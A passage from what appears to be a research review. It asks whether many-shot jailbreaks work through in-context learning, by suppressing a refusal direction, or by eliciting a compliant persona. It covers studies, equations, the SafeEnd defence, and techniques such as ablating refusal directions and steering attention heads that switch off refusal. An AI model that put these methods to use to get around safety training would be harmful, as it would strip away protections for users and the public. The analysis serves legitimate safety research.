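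On this view, safety training makes a model less likely to comply at first but doesn't change how it learns from demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues found evidence that fits this account, though they studied harmless tasks in small models. The attention heads that respond to examples seemed not to adapt during post-training. Other training can have more effect, since Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope by fine-tuning a model specifically against attacks that use harmful demonstrations.

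Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar result with a different formula. They treat the model as choosing among possible tasks, each with a prior probability, and updating on every demonstration. With two candidates, one of which is the harmful behaviour, their assumptions imply

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid n)}{\Pr(\text{other} \mid n)} = \frac{\rho^{+}}{\rho^{-}}\left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{\kappa n}$$

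Here $\rho^{+}$ and $\rho^{-}$ are the priors, $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the probabilities of a demonstration under each candidate, and $\kappa$ is how strongly the model updates on each demonstration. Arora and colleagues fitted their law to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior for harmful answers and for three undesirable personality traits, but with enough demonstrations the updated probability still levelled off at a high value.

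Under both laws, ordinary safety training increases the number of demonstrations the attack needs. In the Bayesian formula, every demonstration multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a lower prior adds a fixed number of demonstrations to the total. In the power law, a higher intercept multiplies the total.

Arora and colleagues also trained small models on synthetic text generated by five different processes, then fine-tuned them to favour one. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the models' priors, but enough of it also weakened their knowledge of the other processes. DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed the models' knowledge of the processes more, including the favoured one. So whether training changes only the priors probably depends on the method and the amount.

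### Harmful demonstrations as implicit fine-tuning

Another version of the view compares a prompt full of examples to a training set. The model's weights stay fixed, but its output changes as if it had taken training steps on them. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, a May 2026 paper, applies this idea to harmful demonstrations.

The researchers first placed between 1 and 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the hidden state at the prompt's last token. They projected it onto two axes they had already found by analysing the main differences in a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts, each presented alone. In both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hidden state began in the harmful region, moved steadily towards the benign side with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and lay entirely on that side with 16.

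To explain the drift, the paper builds on a theorem from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. Let $a(x)$ be the output of an attention layer for a token $x$ on its own, and $a(C,x)$ its output when context $C$ comes first. The feed-forward block then multiplies this output by a weight matrix $W$. The theorem gives the smallest change to $W$ that would reproduce the effect of the context without the context being there:

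$$\Delta W = \frac{W\big(a(C,x) - a(x)\big)\,a(x)^{\top}}{\lVert a(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $a(x)$ gives $W a(C,x)$, exactly what the block receives when the context is present. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended this result to every position and layer of a more realistic transformer, where the block's bias terms also change. They checked it on small transformers solving linear regression problems, one output token at a time.

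The equivalence is exact, but we can infer little about learning from it, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model, and the change it describes is different for each token $x$. Dherin and colleagues also show that the successive changes, as context accumulates, can be written as steps of gradient descent. They point out that this follows from algebra, since any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written that way with a suitable choice of loss. They prove that the steps match training on the task in the examples, but only for a simplified transformer with linear attention and specially chosen weights.

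The May 2026 paper needs more than this. It has to show that harmful demonstrations change the model in the same direction as fine-tuning on harmful replies would. The researchers write the activation $Z$ of the request after $N$ demonstrations as

$$Z^{*}(x) := Z(x;\ \theta - \eta\,\bar{g}) \approx Z(x;\ \theta) - \eta\,J(x)\,\bar{g}, \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_1 + \dots + \nabla \mathcal{L}_N}{N}$$

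where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the training loss on the harmful reply in demonstration $i$, $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient of these losses, $\eta$ is a step size, and $J(x)$ records how the activation responds to small changes in the weights. The approximation is a standard first-order expansion. It assumes that $\eta$ is small and that the activation varies smoothly with the weights.

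The researchers introduce the analogy in the first part of the formula, where they define the effect of the context as a gradient step on the harmful replies. They do not derive this from what attention heads compute. The expansion correctly describes what a small gradient step would do to the activations, but it cannot show that the prompt acts like one. The researchers call the result a proof in their main argument and an approximation in their statement of limitations, and "approximation" is more accurate.

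The formula also does not explain why the drift grows. It uses the average gradient, and the average of 16 similar gradients is about as large as a single one. The shift would grow with the number of demonstrations only if the step size grew too. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and compare the direction its activations moved with the direction of the drift.

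### SafeEnd

The researchers used the analogy to design a defence. If harmful demonstrations act like harmful training steps, a demonstration of refusal should act like a step in the opposite direction. Their method, SafeEnd, adds a fixed exchange to the end of every prompt, after the user's request, in which an assistant declines a harmful request. It requires no training or access to the model's weights.

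In tests with 32 harmful demonstrations, SafeEnd cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 63.5 to 4.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39.5 to 3.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The rates fell from just over 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent in GPT-4o and 4.2 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate against Llama with SafeEnd stayed at about 4 per cent or below with 32 to 256 demonstrations. The paper is inconsistent about the undefended Qwen model, giving its rate of 39.5 per cent for 32 demonstrations in one place and for 256 in another.

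Llama's behaviour in ordinary use changed little. Its average score on seven benchmarks of reasoning, conversation and long documents fell from 33.9 to 33.6, whereas two defences that retrain the model reduced it to 31.3 and 32.1. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones rose from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent, while one of the retraining methods raised it to 28 per cent.

These results support SafeEnd as a defence more than they support the theory behind it. The researchers model the final activation as the sum of a harmful shift and a safe shift, and a sum does not depend on order, but the position of the refusal exchange had a large effect. The same attack on Llama succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time with the exchange at the start of the prompt, 42.5 per cent with it in the middle and 4.2 per cent with it at the end. Anil and colleagues had similarly found that placing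 20 refusals before a long attack on Claude 2.0 reduced its success rate only from 61 to 54 per cent. The effect of real training steps depends somewhat on their order, so the fine-tuning analogy could still hold, but the paper's additive version does not predict this pattern.

One refusal also outweighed as many as 256 harmful demonstrations. The researchers suggest that safety training has mapped many harmful requests to a narrow region of refusals, so a refusal produces an unusually large corrective step, but they report no measurement of those steps. SafeEnd worked equally well against two attacks that escalate over a conversation rather than use many demonstrations, reducing the attacks' success rates to zero in all four models. This suggests that a refusal just before the reply is a strong cue to refuse, whatever the model learned earlier in the prompt.

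### Objections and replies

A shared power law is weak evidence of a shared circuit, because quite different processes produce power laws. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied models that make repeated, independent attempts at a problem. The model learns nothing from one attempt to the next. On any single problem with a success probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. But averaging over problems of different difficulty can turn exponentials into a power law. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

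$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

which for large $k$ is a power law with an exponent of −1. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the logarithm of the average success rate follows a power law only when there are enough very hard problems, distributed in a particular way. They confirmed that individual problems follow exponential curves, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B departed from the power law on the harmful prompts because repeated attempts eventually broke through on every one, leaving no group of very hard prompts.

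Their result does not apply directly to many-shot jailbreaking, because the demonstrations accumulate in one prompt and Anil and colleagues averaged logarithms instead of success rates. But they also averaged over many requests, so the curve for a single request could have a different shape. The slope might then partly reflect how much the requests differ in difficulty, not just how fast the model learns.

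The fits do not identify the mechanism either. Arora and colleagues compared four laws on both harmless and harmful tasks, using seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. Most differences were not statistically significant, so they do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

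Defenders of the shared-mechanism view can reply that it rests on more than the shape of one curve. Harmful curves also kept their slope when the format changed and when safety training suppressed the behaviour, as one would expect if a general learning mechanism were responsible. This is a fair reply, but Anil and colleagues ran neither test on the six harmless benchmarks, so these results have no harmless counterparts for comparison.

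Suppressed refusal could also explain the activation drift. The axes come from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, which a safety-trained model handles differently, and the standard method for finding the refusal direction uses almost the same contrast. If the demonstrations were suppressing refusal, we would therefore expect a request to drift towards the benign side along these axes. Projecting activations onto these axes also hides movement in every other direction, including any that carries a learned task.

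The two explanations are compatible, since ordinary learning could cause the drift and weaker refusal could be its result. To show that harmful demonstrations do something ordinary ones don't, the experiment would need a control with benign conversations of the same length and format. If those also moved the request towards the benign side, the drift could reflect a general lesson to answer whatever the user asks. Dai and Patel study a behavioural form of this question by testing whether benign and harmful compliance add up along a single dimension.

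Some of what looks like learning from harmful demonstrations could be a general weakening of safety behaviour in long contexts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that prompt length affected the success of attacks on several Llama and Qwen models more than the content of the demonstrations did.

Prompt length is unlikely to explain everything, because the drift in activations was complete after 16 demonstrations, far short of the two models' context limits. Anil and colleagues found that content mattered too, since demonstrations from a single unrelated topic failed where a varied set succeeded. Both effects could still contribute, with learning from the examples dominating in short prompts and length adding to it in very long ones.

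## The view that harmful demonstrations work by suppressing refusal

A chat model that refuses a harmful request often has the information needed to answer it. On the refusal view, harmful demonstrations work by weakening the internal signal that makes the model refuse, so that it answers as it would a harmless request. They don't need to teach it anything new. The evidence for this view comes from studies that found such a signal inside chat models and measured how it changes during jailbreaks, although few of those jailbreaks used demonstrations.

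### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each of the chat-format tokens just after the instruction, by which point the model has processed the whole request. They tested the resulting directions on separate prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusal when removed and caused refusal when added, while changing little else.

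Removing the direction from an activation $x$ means computing

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how strongly $x$ points along it. The subtraction removes that component and leaves the part of $x$ at right angles to $\hat{r}$. The researchers did this at every layer and position so that no layer could restore the signal.

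Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. After the ablation, they refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. In these models, the direction is therefore both necessary for refusal and sufficient to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against confusing these two properties.

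Removing the direction changed little else. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 per cent on a test of general knowledge without the direction and 79.9 per cent with it. On school mathematics it scored 90.8 per cent without and 91.2 per cent with. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell consistently across the models, from 61.8 to 59.5 per cent in Llama-3 70B. Arditi and colleagues suggest that some of its questions come close to topics the models refuse. In preliminary tests, they also found no change in the models' chat personality apart from refusal. The refusal view depends on this result, because on that view a model with a weakened refusal signal is otherwise the same helpful assistant.

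Another of their results fits the view less well. With the direction erased, Llama-2 7B answered 79.9 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench without a system prompt, but only 22.6 per cent with its default system prompt, which contains instructions to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues speculate that the model had lost its refusal mechanism but could still follow instructions. If so, text in the prompt can change whether a model complies without acting on this direction, and demonstrations might do the same.

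### More than one direction

A single direction turns out to be a simplification. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They optimised a vector for three goals at once: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such vectors. A cone consists of every combination

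$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ basis vectors $b_i$ at right angles to one another, leaving out the zero vector. Any direction inside the cone controls refusal.

Removing one direction can weaken another in later layers, even if the two are at right angles, because it changes what those layers compute. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that are unaffected when the others are removed. They found several, and conclude that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

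A study that reports a fall along "the" refusal direction might miss other refusal signals that the model keeps. The direction found by averaging also carries information besides refusal. Removing it from Qwen2.5 14B reduced the TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3 per cent, while removing the optimised direction reduced it only to 67.9 per cent. A fall along the averaged direction could therefore partly reflect something other than weaker refusal.

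### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues found a direction in models' activations by comparing harmful requests that models refuse with harmless requests that they answer. This comparison can't show whether the direction represents the harmfulness of the request or the decision to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

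Zhao and colleagues first observed that deleting the markers that close the user's turn makes models refuse harmful instructions much less often. They then recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after those markers. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The model thus seems to represent harm at the end of the instruction and determine its response over the next few tokens.

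Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting a model's average activation at the end of harmless instructions from its average at the end of harmful ones. In Llama 2, this direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another way to tell their roles apart.

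Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They take this as causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement and the refusal direction does not.

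The part about refusal is weaker, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless instruction and a word of refusal. With harmful instructions, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", so the direction may just promote negative words. When a reader of their online summary raised a similar point, Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction may elicit refusal words without representing a decision to decline. The harmfulness result doesn't have this problem, because adding the harmfulness direction produced "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal word.

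The researchers then examined jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. The refusal signal fell overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of the prompts. A detector that used the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75 per cent of successful persuasion attacks, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content, caught 17.8 per cent. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal.

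These findings imply that if harmful demonstrations work by suppressing refusal, adding more of them should lower the refusal signal a few tokens after the final request, while the harmfulness signal at the end of that request stays high. Zhao and colleagues did not test this prediction because their jailbreaks did not include demonstrations.

### How a prompt could weaken refusal

Arditi and colleagues also tested how an attack suppresses the refusal direction, using one optimised suffix that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests. They appended it to 128 harmful requests and used random suffixes of the same length as a control. The optimised suffix lowered activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while the random suffixes had little effect. With the optimised suffix, the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction also shifted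 their attention from the request to the suffix. The experiment covered only one suffix and one small model, though *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports a marked fall along the refusal direction under jailbreak prompts.

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) tested whether many-shot jailbreaking has a similar effect on attention. They measured how strongly the last token of the prompt attends to the harmful request, relative to when the request appears alone. To imitate an attack taking shape, they replaced a share of the surrounding text with a placeholder, varying that share from all to none. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attention to the request fell and attacks succeeded more often as they replaced less of the text. Because the placeholder kept the prompts long, length alone doesn't explain the change.

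A simple calculation shows how a shift in attention could weaken refusal with no learning at all. Suppose a head that supports refusal gives each demonstration $k$ times the attention it gives the request. With $n$ demonstrations, the request receives a share of $1/(1+kn)$. If only the request contributes to the refusal signal $s$, then

$$s(n) = \frac{s(0)}{1+kn}$$

With $k = 0.05$, 60 demonstrations cut the signal to a quarter. For large $n$, the signal falls in proportion to $1/n$, so dilution alone would give a power law.

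But dilution would work equally well with benign conversations, whereas the share of harmful demonstrations made a difference in three of Dai and Patel's four models. Harmful demonstrations also contain harmful requests, which should activate the attention heads that support refusal, so something in the assistant's compliant replies must counteract that effect.

The results of Hu and colleagues also fit ordinary in-context learning, because a model has to attend to its examples to learn from them. Masking the demonstrations stops the model from learning from them as well as stopping them from drawing its attention. Hu and colleagues also reduced the success of a pooled set of attacks by concentrating the models' attention on fewer tokens. They expect this to work whether the attention settles on the request or on the text around it, so the result doesn't show that refusal returns because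 attention returns to the request.

### Heads that fall silent and heads that stay active

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* follows the refusal direction back to individual attention heads, extending earlier work that attributes refusal to particular heads. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Once a head has chosen where to attend, it copies information by multiplying it by two matrices, $W_V$ and then $W_O$. This step is linear, so the part of a head's output that points along a direction $r$ can be traced to a matching direction in its input:

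$$\langle W_O W_V x,\; r\rangle = \langle x,\; W_V^{\top} W_O^{\top} r\rangle$$

The researchers started from the refusal direction in a middle layer (layer 12 in Llama-3 and layer 14 in Llama-2). They applied this identity to every head, summed the results to get a direction for the layer below, and repeated the step down to the first layer. This gave each head a score for how much it contributed to refusal on a given prompt. The method leaves out the feed-forward blocks.

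Next they compared scores on benign requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbroken versions of the same requests, which it answered. About 10,000 attack samples yielded only 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3 in which the model refused the original and answered the attack. The attacks included many-shot jailbreaking, but the researchers pooled it with optimised suffixes and two methods that rewrite the prompt automatically.

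A head counted as responsive to harm if its scores on harmful and benign requests overlapped by less than half. In Llama-3, 118 of the 416 heads examined met this criterion. Under attack, 80 of them behaved much the same, 21 became less active and 17 became more active. In Llama-2, 82 of 480 heads were responsive to harm, of which 43 behaved much the same under attack, 20 became less active and 19 became more active. More than 60 per cent of the heads that became less active were in the first four layers, while those that became more active were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

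To test the suppressed heads, the researchers gave the models plain harmful requests and pushed the heads' outputs against the refusal direction. Pushing eight heads raised the share of requests answered from about zero to 95.0 per cent in Llama-3 and 81.6 per cent in Llama-2. Doing the same to a larger number of randomly chosen heads raised it to only 4.0 and 10.2 per cent, respectively. These early heads therefore behave like safety heads, although the paper calls the heads that stay active "safety-aligned heads". The intervention was stronger than an ordinary ablation because it added a signal against refusal, whereas ablation only removes a signal for it. The test shows one way to stop a model refusing, and the researchers do not claim that real attacks work only this way.

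For the heads that stay active, they applied the same push during successful attacks and measured average activity in the middle layers.

| Model | Plain harmful request | Successful attack | Attack, persistent heads pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |

The persistent heads contribute to the remaining activity, but most of it survives the intervention, so other components must sustain it too. Even before the intervention, the attack had weakened the signal to 56 per cent of its normal level in Llama-2 and 72 per cent in Llama-3, so "persistent" here means reduced but still substantial.

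The researchers also divided each head's score among the prompt's tokens. The tokens of the harmful request affected both groups of heads about equally, while the text added by the attack lowered the early heads' scores and raised the middle-layer heads' scores. In many-shot jailbreaking, the added text consists of harmful requests with helpful replies. If the middle-layer heads stay active, they may be responding to the harm in these demonstrations, so their activity would not show that the model still recognises the final request as harmful.

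### A component that jailbreaks share

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts in seven models. Four of the models (two Vicuna models, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B) were easy to jailbreak, and the other three were better-defended Llama models. For each effective type, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations on a request with the jailbreak and without it. The resulting jailbreak vector summarises how that type of attack changes the model's internal state.

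In the four weaker models, the vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. The researchers then subtracted each vector from the activations during attacks that had previously succeeded, including attacks of other types. On average, fewer than 5 per cent of these attacks still worked, compared with 57 to 71 per cent when the researchers subtracted a random vector of the same length. Subtracting the attack vectors lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points, but it mostly produced direct refusals, while subtracting the random vector often produced noise.

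Ball and colleagues next asked whether the common component is a loss of perceived harmfulness. They built a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful questions and harmless rewrites. Successful jailbreaks reduced the activations' similarity to this vector in most models, but barely did so in MPT 7B. The size of the reduction didn't predict how often a jailbreak worked.

They also removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction. The share of attacks that still worked rose from 2.3 to 48.0 per cent in Vicuna 13B and from 0 to 58.3 per cent in Llama 2 13B, but only from 4.5 to 6.6 per cent in MPT 7B. So reduced harmfulness accounts for much of what the vectors share in most models, but not all of it. After the removal, the jailbreak vectors were still nearly as similar to one another as before. Part of what remains could be a learned tendency to comply,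 which would fit the view that demonstrations work by ordinary in-context learning, but the experiment does not show whether it is.

### Has the signal gone or not?

*Robust Harmful Features* reports that harm-related activity persists during successful attacks, while Ball and colleagues report that it falls. The results differ less than they seem to, because activity in the first paper also fell, to between half and three-quarters of its usual level. Ball and colleagues measured the residual stream as a whole, where this activity can weaken even when some of the heads that write to the stream become more active. Their clearest results also come from models that were easy to jailbreak, whereas the Llama models in *Robust Harmful Features* were hard to jailbreak.

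The two groups may also have given different names to largely the same signal. In the 2024 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues say they read the harmfulness vector at the marker that ends the instruction. Zhao and colleagues find the harmfulness signal on the last word of the instruction and the refusal signal after the instruction ends. Some of the drop in "harmfulness" that Ball and colleagues measured may therefore be a drop in refusal. They were aware of this problem and repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over every token of the prompt. Their conclusions were similar, but the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. *Robust Harmful Features* has the reverse problem, because the "harmful features" it reports as persistent are activity along a refusal direction.

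The choice of layer makes the confusion more likely. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The two were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. *Robust Harmful Features* took its refusal direction from layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3-8B, and Ball and colleagues also worked in the middle layers. In these layers, a researcher can't easily tell a model that still recognises harm from one that is still inclined to refuse.

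Working at layer 27, where the directions are distinct, Chua and colleagues found that successful attacks differ in which signal they suppress.

| Attack | Harmfulness at the end of the request | Refusal at the end of the prompt | Harmfulness while the model replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the model as another character | High | Suppressed | High |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | High | High |
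| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The last column gives the signal for each type of attack at the reply token where it peaked, because attacks differ in where the reply shows signs of harm and refusal. The model represented its own output as harmful even when it had not represented the request that way, but by then it had already begun to comply. So a study can find the representation of harmfulness suppressed or intact depending on its mix of attacks and on whether it measures before or during the reply.

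Only the first attack in the table matches the refusal view exactly. Rewording the request left the refusal direction active, and the model complied anyway. This contradicts the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress refusal before the reply, and shows that a strong signal along the measured direction doesn't guarantee a refusal. Chua and colleagues did not include many-shot jailbreaking among the three attacks, so where it would fall in the table is unknown.

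### Evidence about demonstrations alone

Pooling attacks is a reasonable way to study what jailbreaks have in common, but the pooled average may not describe each attack. The 176 successful pairs for Llama-3 come from several methods, and a strong effect in one could hide the lack of an effect in another. Ball and colleagues say that jailbreaks with many demonstrations "may operate through distinctly different processes" and leave them for later work.

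One of their 26 attack types uses examples. The appendix to the 2024 version by Ball and colleagues describes it as a prompt that shows the model a few samples from a dataset of inappropriate requests and answers, then asks it to extend the dataset. It was among the most effective types, succeeding on 86 to 99 per cent of the harmful questions in the four weaker models. Subtracting its vector stopped all but 0 to 7 per cent of the successful attacks of every type. In the 2024 version, adding the vector to plain harmful requests made the same models answer 44 to 79 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 19 per cent for a random vector. An attack with examples therefore moves these models in much the same direction as attacks without them, which supports the refusal view. But the prompt has only a few examples and also includes explicit instructions and a required output format, so the vector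 mixes several influences.

The experiment that varies only the demonstrations is in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. As demonstrations accumulated, the same request drifted from the harmful to the benign side. The experiment doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal, so the drift could mean that the model stopped representing the request as harmful, or that it still did but became less likely to refuse.

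### Suppression as a result of learning

Like the activation drift, a fall in the refusal signal could result from ordinary in-context learning. Every measurement of the refusal direction would then match the refusal view's predictions, even though in-context learning caused the fall. To support the refusal view as a separate explanation, researchers would have to show that the signal falls without such learning.

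Anil and colleagues found that harmful demonstrations made Claude 2.0 more likely to insult the user and to give psychopathic answers to personality questionnaires. Weaker refusal alone would not obviously have these effects, since a helpful assistant that stops refusing need not become insulting. In preliminary tests, Arditi and colleagues saw no such change in personality after removing the refusal direction. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that demonstrations teach the model something, at least for these behaviours. The refusal view is more plausible for requests for harmful information, where the model only needs to use knowledge it already has.

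Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories of harm, while harmfulness directions vary more. If demonstrations simply weakened a shared refusal signal, examples from one topic should make a model answer requests about another. But the attack by Anil and colleagues needed a varied set of examples to do this, which looks more like generalisation from examples, where variety supports a broader conclusion. The refusal view could explain this result if demonstrations acted on the harmfulness signal for each topic, but it would then have to give up its distinctive claim that the model still recognises the request as harmful.

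Other results favour suppression. SafeEnd counters a long attack with a single refusal, which is easier to explain if the demonstrations only suppressed a refusal mechanism that remained intact than if they taught the model something lasting. Dai and Patel also found that Llama-3.1-8B could learn a demonstrated format and still refuse, which suggests that compliance depends on more than learning the pattern.

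## The view that harmful demonstrations draw out a compliant persona

A language model first learns from text by all kinds of people, including some who would help with almost anything. Post-training then gives it the character of an assistant that declines harmful requests. On the persona view, a prompt full of harmful demonstrations is evidence that the assistant in this transcript is a different character, one who would comply. The model can already answer the final request, and on this view the demonstrations make it more likely to reply as that character.

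This view would explain why Anil and colleagues needed varied demonstrations to make an attack work on a new topic. Harmful answers about a single topic barely distinguish a character who is careless only about that topic from one who will help with anything, while answers about many topics fit the second character much better.

### In-context learning as inference

The idea that a model infers something hidden from its prompt comes from work on harmless tasks. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suppose that every training document has a latent concept, an unstated property that shapes the whole document. A short biography, for example, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to infer its concept from the opening sentences.

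The same habit would let it learn from examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, gives its highest probability to "Polish". Many other words could follow her name, but the examples point to nationality. Formally, the prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

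$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

By Bayes' rule, the weight of a wrong concept $\theta$ relative to the right one $\theta^*$ after $n$ examples is

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\theta^*\mid\text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\;e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}$$

where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example, which is negative when the examples fit $\theta$ worse than $\theta^*$. If each example is half as likely under the wrong concept, ten examples cut its relative weight by a factor of about a thousand. The model doesn't learn a new skill. It settles on a concept it already had.

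A prompt of this kind is unlike ordinary text, since biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's prediction still approaches the best possible one as examples are added, provided each example gives more information about the concept than is lost through these unnatural jumps. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly, that a simple random process (a hidden Markov model) generated the training documents, and that the concept in the prompt appeared in training.

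They also trained small networks on synthetic text built this way. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned from examples in the prompt, so the Bayesian account doesn't depend on the transformer architecture.

The persona view puts the speaker's character in place of the concept. Character suits this role because it usually stays the same through a document and affects everything the speaker says.

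### An equation for the switch

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this idea into an equation that they can fit to real models. They consider one target persona $c$ and its complement $c'$, which covers every way of behaving that doesn't match $c$. After $N$ demonstrations of the persona, with a steering vector for it added at strength $m$, the log-odds are

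$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $b$ is the prior (how strongly the model leans towards the persona before any demonstration), $a$ is the model's sensitivity to steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set how quickly evidence builds up.

The last term starts from a rule in which each demonstration that doesn't fit a hypothesis counts against it by a fixed amount. Every demonstration here fits $c$, so the evidence against $c'$ should grow in proportion to $N$. Real models learn more slowly, as the power laws of Anil and colleagues showed, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the evidence by a discount $N^{-\alpha}$. They added the discount to match observed behaviour, and it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. With $\alpha = 0$ and no steering, the equation reduces to the two-candidate law of Arora and colleagues.

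With $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the evidence is the square root of $N$. We can then compare no steering with steering that adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Demonstrations | Log-odds, no steering | Probability of persona, no steering | Probability with steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 16 | −2 | 11.9% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88.1% |
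| 64 | 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

Without steering, the first four demonstrations have almost no noticeable effect. The persona goes from unlikely to dominant between 16 and 64 demonstrations, and its probability rises little after 100. Yet its log-odds rise by the same amount at every row. The apparent jump comes from converting log-odds into a probability, so a jailbreak can suddenly start working without any sudden change inside the model.

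The switch happens where the log-odds reach zero, at

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The switch occurs at 36 demonstrations without steering, 16 with it, and 64 if the vector's sign is reversed. Safety training that lowered $b$ from −6 to −8 would also move the switch to 64.

### How well the equation fits

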